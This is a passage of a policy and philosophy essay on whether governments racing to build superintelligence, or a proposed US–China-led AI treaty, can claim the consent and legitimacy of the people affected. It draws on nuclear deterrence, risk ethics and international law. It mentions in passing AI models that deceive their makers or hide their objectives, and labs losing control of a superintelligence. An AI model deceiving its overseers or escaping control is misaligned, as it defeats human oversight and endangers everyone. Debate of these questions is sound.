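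Governments made the system of states and could change parts of it together. Blaming only the system explains why nobody could stop the AI race, but it leaves citizens with no one to vote out. How much each government is to blame for the system's faults presumably depends on how much power it had to change them.

### Never asking, and being refused

Unwillingness is harder to excuse than inability, because proposing a treaty takes very little effort. The test in the Swiss case doesn't require certainty that a proposal would have made a difference, which weakens the defense that a rival would have refused. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the rival would accept, and the treaty would have cut the risk of everyone in the United States dying from 10% to 5%. Failing to propose it then added one percentage point to the risk, or 3.4 million expected deaths in a population of about 340 million.

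A more respectable defence, which Bessent might offer, is that the government honestly thought a treaty would make its people less safe. It might be wrong, but governments often make honest mistakes about national defence. The mistake would count much more heavily against a government that hid contrary evidence from voters or never examined the question.

If a rival refuses a government's offer to coordinate, the blame shifts to the rival only if the offer was fair. One test is whether the government would accept the same offer if the two countries changed places. The United States probably would not have accepted the Baruch Plan in the Soviet Union's position. A rival might also have a good reason to refuse, for instance if the proposed inspections would expose its nuclear forces.

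A government whose rival refuses to coordinate still has to decide whether to race. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls that the US Catholic bishops faced a similar question in a 1983 letter and gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance", as a transitional strategy on the way to disarmament. By that standard, the government could keep up with its rival only while it looked for a way to stop. The condition is easy to abuse, because leaders can describe almost any arms build-up as temporary. The nuclear powers still haven't disarmed, more than forty years after the letter.

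Cheating on a signed treaty most clearly counts against a government's legitimacy, because the government knew about the danger, agreed to reduce it and then broke its word, probably without telling its own people. For example, the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak killed Soviet citizens, and the anthrax came from a weapons programme that their government had promised not to have.

Not every violation is the government's decision. If a company hid a training run despite regular inspections, the government may have taken reasonable care. Treaty law also lets a state suspend a treaty with a rival that has seriously breached it. A government that did so openly would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy than one that cheated and later said it did so because everyone else was cheating.

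### Did voters consent to nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a government exposing its whole population to the risk of sudden mass death. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the Harvard professor Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. In 1974 President Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead.

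In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), Scarry says the US Constitution put two checks on war. Congress had to declare it, and enough citizens had to be willing to fight it. She attributes the South's defeat in the American Civil War partly to the 250,000 soldiers who deserted. A president can launch nuclear missiles without Congress or an army. In an interview quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *scarry thoughts* (2014), she compares nuclear weapons to torture, in which the injured person does not consent.

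The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a related worry in 1953, when he wrote that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). In his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he asked whether such complicated decisions should belong to guardians, an elite with both the knowledge to identify the public good and the virtue to pursue it. He rejected the idea, partly because choices about nuclear strategy depend on moral judgements, in which experts have no special authority. An AI engineer may likewise know best whether a model is likely to deceive its makers, but that doesn't qualify her to decide whether a 2% risk of catastrophe is worth a cure for cancer.

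Defenders of deterrence can reply that voters had chances to reject it. In 1983 Britain's Labour Party promised a non-nuclear defence policy and won only 28% of the vote. The next year Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, lost 49 of the 50 American states to Ronald Reagan.

That is some evidence of consent, but elections combine many issues. Polls in the early 1980s found that most Americans supported a freeze, so many of Reagan's voters must have disagreed with him about it. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, adds that approving a budget for nuclear weapons isn't the same as consenting to their use. Deterrence also makes it hard for voters to choose, because a candidate who would never launch has to sound like one who would for the threat to work.

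Voters have also known little about what they were approving. In a 2004 poll, most Americans guessed that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons, when it had thousands. Van Buuren cites a count showing that US documents on nuclear matters take an average of 57 years to become public.

Some of these problems come from policy and others from the weapons themselves. Van Buuren thinks governments could reduce secrecy and involve more people in decisions, especially about striking first. But nothing can make a nuclear war slow enough for the public to stop, or confine its effects to the country whose citizens voted.

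A lack of consent is harder to excuse in AI development than in the use of nuclear weapons, because a legislature has time to debate and vote. A president may have minutes to answer a missile attack, but a frontier training run can take months, and companies plan their data centres years ahead. Company executives also make many of the main decisions about frontier AI, and unlike the president, they are not elected.

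Scarry's critics raise a problem that also applies to AI. *Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard, called her argument about consent legally interesting but highly abstract, and *Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, asked how anyone would abolish nuclear weapons. Showing that people never agreed to a danger doesn't show that their government had a safer choice. If a rival has refused every fair offer, a government that stops alone exposes its people to a risk they may not have agreed to either.

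### Is it wrong to expose people to a risk if nothing happens?

Most people think a drunk driver wrongs the people he passes, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. If they are right, a government that recklessly raced to build superintelligence might have wronged its citizens even if the technology turned out to be safe.

Philosophers disagree about why this would be wrong. Stephen Perry argues that a risk is not itself a harm, since someone who never learns of it and never suffers from it is no worse off. John Oberdiek replies that exposing people to risk takes away safe options. If somebody hides traps on half the paths through a wood, walkers have fewer safe routes even if they never step on one. On this view, AI risk could be a serious imposition because people have nowhere safe to go.

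But if people have a right not to face any risk without their consent, hardly anyone could do anything. A single pedestrian could forbid all driving by refusing to accept the danger. Driving kills about 40,000 Americans each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500, yet it is allowed without each pedestrian's consent. Robert Nozick discussed a version of this problem in 1974, and philosophers have since looked for a rule that would allow driving but not every other risk.

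The simplest rule is to allow an activity if its total benefits exceed its total harms. This would allow driving, but it would also allow a factory to put all its risk on one poor village if everyone else gained enough.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts instead from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. He thinks this right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian is at risk from cars, but she also benefits from ambulances and from food delivered by lorry. Villagers who breathe a factory's fumes but get none of its income have no such advantage.

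An AI race might pass Hansson's test if the medicines and wealth it produced reached everybody. It would be less likely to pass if most of the gains went to the owners of a few companies, or if slower development would bring similar benefits with much less danger. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a race would disagree about these facts, but they could use the test to identify which facts matter.

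In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tests an action by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. It is unreasonable to reject a principle that lets people drive carefully, because a ban on driving would burden nearly everyone, but reasonable to reject one that lets them drive drunk. Scanlon compares individual complaints rather than totals, so a million people's small conveniences can't simply be added up to outweigh one person's death.

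This creates a difficulty, because careful drivers will almost certainly kill someone. If the victim's complaint is that she died, it seems stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Johann Frick and others answer that we should compare people's prospects before anyone knows who the victim will be. At that point, each person faces a tiny risk and gets a large benefit.

That answer is much less reassuring for AI. If there is a 1% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, each person's annual chance of dying from it is 1%, about 85 times the average American's risk of dying on the roads. Even someone who considers only her own prospects could reasonably reject that risk unless the benefits to her were enormous. If the annual chance were one in a million, her objection would be much weaker.

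Comparing policies by each person's prospects also overlooks whether everyone could die together. A policy that will certainly kill 1% of the population at random gives each person the same chance of dying as a policy with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Most people would probably think the second was worse, because it could leave no survivors to recover and no future generations.

### Can a majority accept the risk for everyone else?

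When a majority sets a speed limit, it accepts some risk on behalf of people who voted the other way. It is fair to ask dissenters to accept that risk when it is small, they share the benefits, and they can try to reverse the decision later. Van Buuren points out that a nuclear war could destroy the institutions voters would use to hold their leaders responsible, and an AI catastrophe might do the same.

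But dissenters can't have a veto either. If 10% of the population could forbid frontier AI, they would harm people with diseases that it might have cured. Either choice exposes some people to a risk that others chose for them. A majority's claim to decide seems strongest when the danger is low and a bad decision can be reversed, and weakest when the decision could kill everyone.

Foreigners have a stronger complaint than citizens who dissent, because foreigners had no vote. About 77 million people, just under 1% of the world's population, voted for the winner of the 2024 American presidential election. The other 99% would face much the same danger as those voters if an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligence.

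Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that democracies should include everyone whose interests might be affected by any possible decision. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what the voters choose, so it can't be used to determine who gets to vote. Taken literally, Goodin's principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. He accepted that this was impractical and considered alternatives, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate them. Compensation can't help people who have been killed, so limits on what states may do are the remaining option for catastrophic risks.

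A narrower principle gives a say only to the people a state coerces. Van Buuren thinks nuclear deterrence meets even this test, because it threatens the whole world with punishment. A company in California that endangers Kenyans by accident doesn't coerce them, so they would have a claim under Goodin's principle but perhaps not under this one. They would have a claim under the narrower principle if the American government used AI to threaten Kenya.

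Courts have disagreed about whether people can hold a foreign state responsible for harm. *Disruption Special Climate Considerations and Striking the Balance* discusses a case in which six young people from Portugal sued their own country and 32 others over climate change. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that the other 32 states had no jurisdiction over the applicants, and that the applicants should have tried the Portuguese courts first. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, by contrast, considers that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it began on the state's own territory.

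A government can't let every foreigner vote on its AI policy, but it could warn other governments of serious dangers, listen to their objections and accept outside inspection. Their silence wouldn't amount to consent. A poor country might stay quiet because it depended on American aid.

Future people can't object. The International Court treated their interests as plainly relevant to climate policy, but philosophers find it hard to say how a decision today could wrong them. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that major policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. Someone born in 2100 into a world damaged by an AI race might never have existed without the race. If AI killed everyone, there would be no future people to complain, and Scanlon's method, which relies on the complaints of particular people, can't easily explain what is wrong with that.

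Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person. If he was right, the people alive now can't make extinction acceptable by all agreeing to risk it. But future people would also inherit the benefits of any AI that worked, so their interests don't automatically favour a ban. They do favour a delay if it makes AI much safer, because it makes no difference to someone born in 2100 whether a cure arrives in 2040 or 2050, even though 2050 is too late for many people alive today.

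## Would a treaty strong enough to work have the consent of those it binds?

A treaty that prevented an AI catastrophe would also impose burdens on people who never agreed to it. Countries that hadn't signed might lose access to chips or face attack. Researchers might have to answer inspectors' questions and keep their results to themselves. Voters might live for decades under emergency rules meant to prevent a disaster that never came.

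### One country that says no

If the United States and China banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations by treaty, a Brazilian company could still lawfully start one the next day, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the ban would bind Brazil only if Brazil accepted it in writing. Most treaties can still work if a few countries stay out, but a limit on superintelligence might not, because a single country with enough chips could build what all the others had given up.

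Guzman (2011) argues in *Against Consent* that international law gives each state too much power to block changes that would help nearly everyone. Suppose a training limit is worth 10 to each of nine countries but costs a tenth country 20, because it would have to close its most successful industry. The ten would gain 70 overall, but the tenth will refuse. The other nine could pay it 21 and still gain 69. But the tenth might hold out for 80, and others might exaggerate their own losses to get paid. Bargaining also gets harder as the number of countries grows. Guzman points out that 23 states negotiated the first world trade agreement after the Second World War, while the talks that began in 2001, which eventually involved more than 150 states, stalled.

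Guzman accepts that consent protects states from harmful rules, but notes that a parliament requiring every member's agreement to pass a law would give tiny groups a veto, which most people would call undemocratic. International law already makes some exceptions to the need for consent. *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* explains that the rules against slavery, torture and genocide bind even states that never expressly accepted them. Some treaties also create standing conferences of their members, which *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* compares to legislatures, but these conferences don't normally bind countries outside the treaty.

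Guzman wants international organisations to issue more recommendations without unanimous approval, and other states to put more pressure on reluctant governments to follow them. This might spread good rules for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't stop a government determined to build superintelligence. He opposes giving these organisations unlimited power, partly because nobody elects them directly.

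Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, has some sympathy for this kind of argument but finds it one-sided because it neglects who should decide. He also sees governments bypassing consent through informal arrangements that favour a few powerful states. Governments can also apply their own laws abroad. Countries never agreed on a global competition treaty, but since a 1945 ruling in a case against the aluminium company Alcoa, American courts have applied American law to some foreign deals that affect the American market. US controls on chips made abroad with American technology work in a similar way.

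Many weak states may already have little real power to refuse consent. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in their *Comment on Nico Krisch*, say that consent is often a formality that hides submission to power. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared such consent to the kind people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system. If so, overriding a small country's veto takes away less than it seems to. But a small country's consent to an AI treaty would also mean little if it signed only to keep its supply of chips.

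The UN Security Council could legally bind a country that refuses to sign a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all UN members to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including members that had never signed the relevant treaties. It could do something similar for AI training if no permanent member used its veto. Countries agree to carry out the Council's decisions when they join the UN, so this has some basis in consent, although a country that joined in 1960 is unlikely to have had superintelligence in mind.

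### Enforcing a limit on outsiders

International law gives the United States and China much more freedom to withhold chips than to use force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or some other legal duty requires it to continue. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. Two countries can't waive that rule for a third, so the MIRI draft's clause on force would add no legal right to bomb a data centre in a state that never joined. Its supporters would have to argue that self-defence covers force against an AI project that hasn't attacked anyone.

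The moral case for force doesn't depend on a treaty. If a man is building a bomb in his flat, his neighbours may stop him even though he never promised them anything. But every neighbour has that right against anyone in the building who makes a bomb. Likewise, if the United States may stop a dangerous project in Brazil, Brazil may stop one in California. Brazil has no realistic way to do that, which is a good reason to give it some say in what American companies may build.

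Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join the MIRI treaty once they understand the danger, and they would keep sanctions in reserve for the rest. They would put the United States and China in charge, partly because a treaty with few decision-makers is easier to change, though those two governments rule only about a fifth of the world's people.

In 2024 a UN advisory body counted how many of the UN's 193 members took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of the initiatives, 68 had joined at least one but not all, and 118 had joined none. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) leaves out the 68 and reports that only seven countries took part. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so only G7 members could have joined all seven. Most governments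 had no part in these initiatives, but some of the initiatives were never open to them.

Since then, every UN member has been able to attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues see it as part of a growing agreement on rules based on human rights (*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), though they work for an advocacy group that proposed some of these ideas. The dialogue can't limit anyone's training runs.

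Countries without frontier laboratories might want stricter rules than the great powers do. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a 22-country declaration that called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before release and suggested a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Mills, the United States, China and Britain declined to sign.

It is harder to say what representation outsiders should get. Christiano bases his defence of democratic authority on an equal say, but he thinks states should negotiate fairly and choose which treaties to join, rather than set up a world parliament. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that this system can cope with countries having unequal stakes in a rule because they are free to stay out. On Christiano's view, giving countries with unequal stakes equal votes would make the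 resulting law illegitimate. An AI treaty that punished countries for staying out would remove their freedom to do so.

Because its member states differ in size, the European Union requires most decisions to have the support of 55% of them, containing 65% of the population. A worldwide AI body could set its thresholds the same way. But the United States and China together have too few people to block a decision under that rule, so they would probably refuse it. They might be more willing to give outsiders a hearing and an independent finding before any sanctions.

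### What a legislature could approve in the open

Kant wrote in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. This test allows some secrecy under a treaty, because a government can often announce a rule without revealing how it will apply it on a particular day. For example, police can tell drivers that they set speed traps without saying where they will be that day.

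A government can also run a secret policy under a public law. In 2001 the US Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism cases. A secret court later accepted that this covered records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this collection. To avoid this with AI, a legislature could require the government to publish its interpretation of the law, even if individual cases stayed secret.

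| Measure | What a public law could set out | What might have to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who must register, and above what number of chips | Exact locations, which would help spies and attackers |
| Surprise inspections | Inspectors' powers and owners' rights | Which site they will visit next |
| Questioning researchers | Who must answer, and their right to a lawyer | Informants' names |
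| Watching researchers' messages | The grounds for a warrant | Who is under investigation |
| Limits on publishing | The general subjects covered | Dangerous results, and perhaps the list of banned methods |

Chip registers and surprise inspections are the measures legislators could most easily approve openly. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets owners refuse an inspection until the government gets a warrant.

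Watching researchers is harder to justify, because even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 50,000 people know enough to advance frontier AI and 50 of them work on a secret project. A screening system that flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent would flag 45 members of the project and about 500 other people, so more than nine in ten suspects would have done nothing wrong. A legislature could approve such a system openly, but voters might change their minds once they knew these numbers.

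Limits on publishing are the hardest to reconcile with openness. If a list of banned methods were precise enough for honest researchers to obey, a secret project could use it to learn which methods were worth trying. A vague law would avoid that problem but leave researchers unsure what was legal. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, based on interviews with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, notes that controls on AI would go against the spirit, and perhaps the letter, of the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

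The US government tried something similar in 1979, when it got a court order temporarily blocking the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Building a hydrogen bomb also requires rare materials, while someone who read about a better way to train AI might need only chips.

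Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current path is riskier. A government that can search data centres and question researchers could use those powers against its critics. The LessWrong essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a strong global government would probably increase the risk of existential catastrophe. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that such a government might be needed if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. The MIRI treaty would stop well short of a world government, but the essay's objection becomes more serious if better algorithms force inspectors to monitor ever smaller computers.

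### A disaster nobody sees

Governments that use emergency powers often count on the public's approval afterwards, but as Slate pointed out, people never see a disaster that their government has prevented. This means a more effective policy leaves less evidence that anyone needed it.

People would learn little from a treaty's success. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the warnings about AI are right. If they are right, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 30% without a treaty and 3% with one. If they are wrong, there is no danger either way. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, she should lower her belief in the warnings to 41% if there was no treaty, but only to 49% if there was one. With a treaty, she would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it had been worthwhile.

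Companies and governments had a milder version of this problem before 2000, when they spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have misread the date. Very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that experts had exaggerated the danger. The sceptics could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few problems. A worldwide AI treaty would allow no such comparison, because it would bind every country. The Montreal Protocol was easier to defend because scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and watch it slow.

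Approval afterwards is therefore a poor test of an AI treaty. Such a test would also suit a government that wanted to keep its powers, since leaders could take credit for every year without a catastrophe, whether or not the danger had been real. Slate proposes a theory of when governments may act on foresight, drawing on a discussion in the Talmud of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

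Governments could also ask for approval beforehand and make their reasoning easier to check. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, urges scholars to state their moral and factual assumptions and let more people share in the judgement. A government might say publicly what evidence would lead it to lift the limits, such as independent tests showing that a method can detect an AI system's hidden objectives. Voters couldn't observe a catastrophe that had been prevented, but they could see whether the government kept to its conditions.

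### One draft against one standard

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard for judging international institutions that falls between state consent and world democracy. They think the consent of dictatorships can't make an institution legitimate, because those governments have no legitimacy to pass on. They also think world democracy isn't feasible, because no worldwide public debates common problems and accepts common decisions. Their standard requires less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need to cooperate.

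Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. The MIRI draft does badly by this standard. One of its two governing states isn't a democracy, and the other members can't vote on amendments that bind them. A democracy that wanted to leave would have to spend a year giving up its large chip clusters, so its continued membership might not show that it still consented. Members could show their consent by reaffirming the treaty every few years, an option Buchanan and Keohane raise.

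An institution must also not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and enough to live on. The draft's limits on AI research violate none of these, but enforcing the limits might. An attack on a data centre could kill its staff, and broad sanctions could leave people hungry.

The third requirement is that the institution provides benefits people couldn't get without it, and that no clearly better alternative is feasible. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will think the MIRI treaty easily meets this requirement, while people who think testing and liability laws would be enough will think it doesn't. Ten years without a catastrophe under the treaty wouldn't settle their disagreement.

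Institutions should also do what they claim to do. Buchanan and Keohane cite the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. They would presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermined its goals. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block a finding that it has broken the rules. If the greatest danger comes from those two countries, that veto looks like a procedure that would predictably undermine the treaty's goals.

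Their last requirement is that outsiders must be able to find out how the institution works, criticise it and press for changes to its goals and to the people it answers to. The MIRI draft relies on secret intelligence and restricts the research of many people who could judge whether its thresholds still made sense. An independent scientist might suspect that a limit was ten times too strict but be unable to run or publish the experiment that would show it.

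Buchanan and Keohane treat most of these requirements as strengthening a claim to legitimacy, and they allow exceptions. An institution could fall short on one or two and still be legitimate if it were able and willing to correct its faults, the alternative were bad enough and nothing better were available. Supporters of the MIRI treaty could reasonably appeal to this exception, but they would have to show that all three conditions were met, and a government that wanted more power would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how bad the alternative was.

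This standard may also be too lenient for an AI treaty. Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and said they asked less of these bodies than people ask of states because the bodies generally can't use force. A council that could approve the bombing of a data centre should have to meet a higher standard. As written, the MIRI draft has a weak claim to legitimacy, though negotiators could fix several of its faults without raising the training limit.

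### What safeguards would cost

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. The economic historian Robert Higgs showed in 1987 that the American government often kept powers it gained in a crisis, and a book review from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the same worry about efforts to prevent existential risks. Sunset clauses help only if legislators are willing to let powers expire. The 2001 law on business records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

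Like Plan A's target date, an end date for the whole treaty would give each side a reason to prepare for the next race. If the training limit expired every four years and each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the limit would have only a 66% chance of surviving four renewals. Putting end dates on the most intrusive domestic powers, such as questioning researchers, and letting the training limit and chip register continue until someone votes to end them would be safer.

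Legislative review would give elected representatives a chance to stop a mistake, but it takes time. A 60-day debate over how to respond to a violation would take about a third of the 5.7-month window that Gan calculated for the second year of a pause. Governments could act at once and let the measure lapse unless the legislature approved it within 60 days. That would work for sanctions but not for an air strike, which nobody can undo. Open debate would also show Beijing how reluctant Congress was to act, while Washington would learn much less from China's legislature.

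Publishing inspection results would help outsiders judge whether a treaty was working. A yearly count of inspections, registered chips and confirmed violations would reveal little sensitive information, and the United States published similar totals under New START. But a full account of how inspectors found a hidden data centre would help others avoid detection. Publicity can also make a dispute harder to settle, because a government that might have quietly closed an illegal site may defend it once the site is public knowledge.

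Appeals would protect companies and researchers from false accusations. The Security Council learned the importance of appeals after it froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European order against him, partly because he had no real chance to see and answer the evidence. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 the Council removed Kadi from its sanctions list.

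An AI treaty could halt a suspicious training run before hearing the owner's appeal, so that appealing wouldn't give a violator time to finish. An innocent owner would bear the cost of the delay. If chips rent for $2.50 an hour each, stopping 10,000 of them for 30 days would cost $18 million, which the treaty body could repay if the suspicion proved wrong.

States often accept a court's authority only until it becomes inconvenient. Guzman recalls that Canada once passed a law letting it board Spanish and Portuguese fishing boats in international waters, two days after withdrawing disputes of that kind from the International Court of Justice. An AI treaty could prevent this by making accepting the court's authority a condition of membership, but the United States and China would then have to give up the veto that the MIRI draft offers them.
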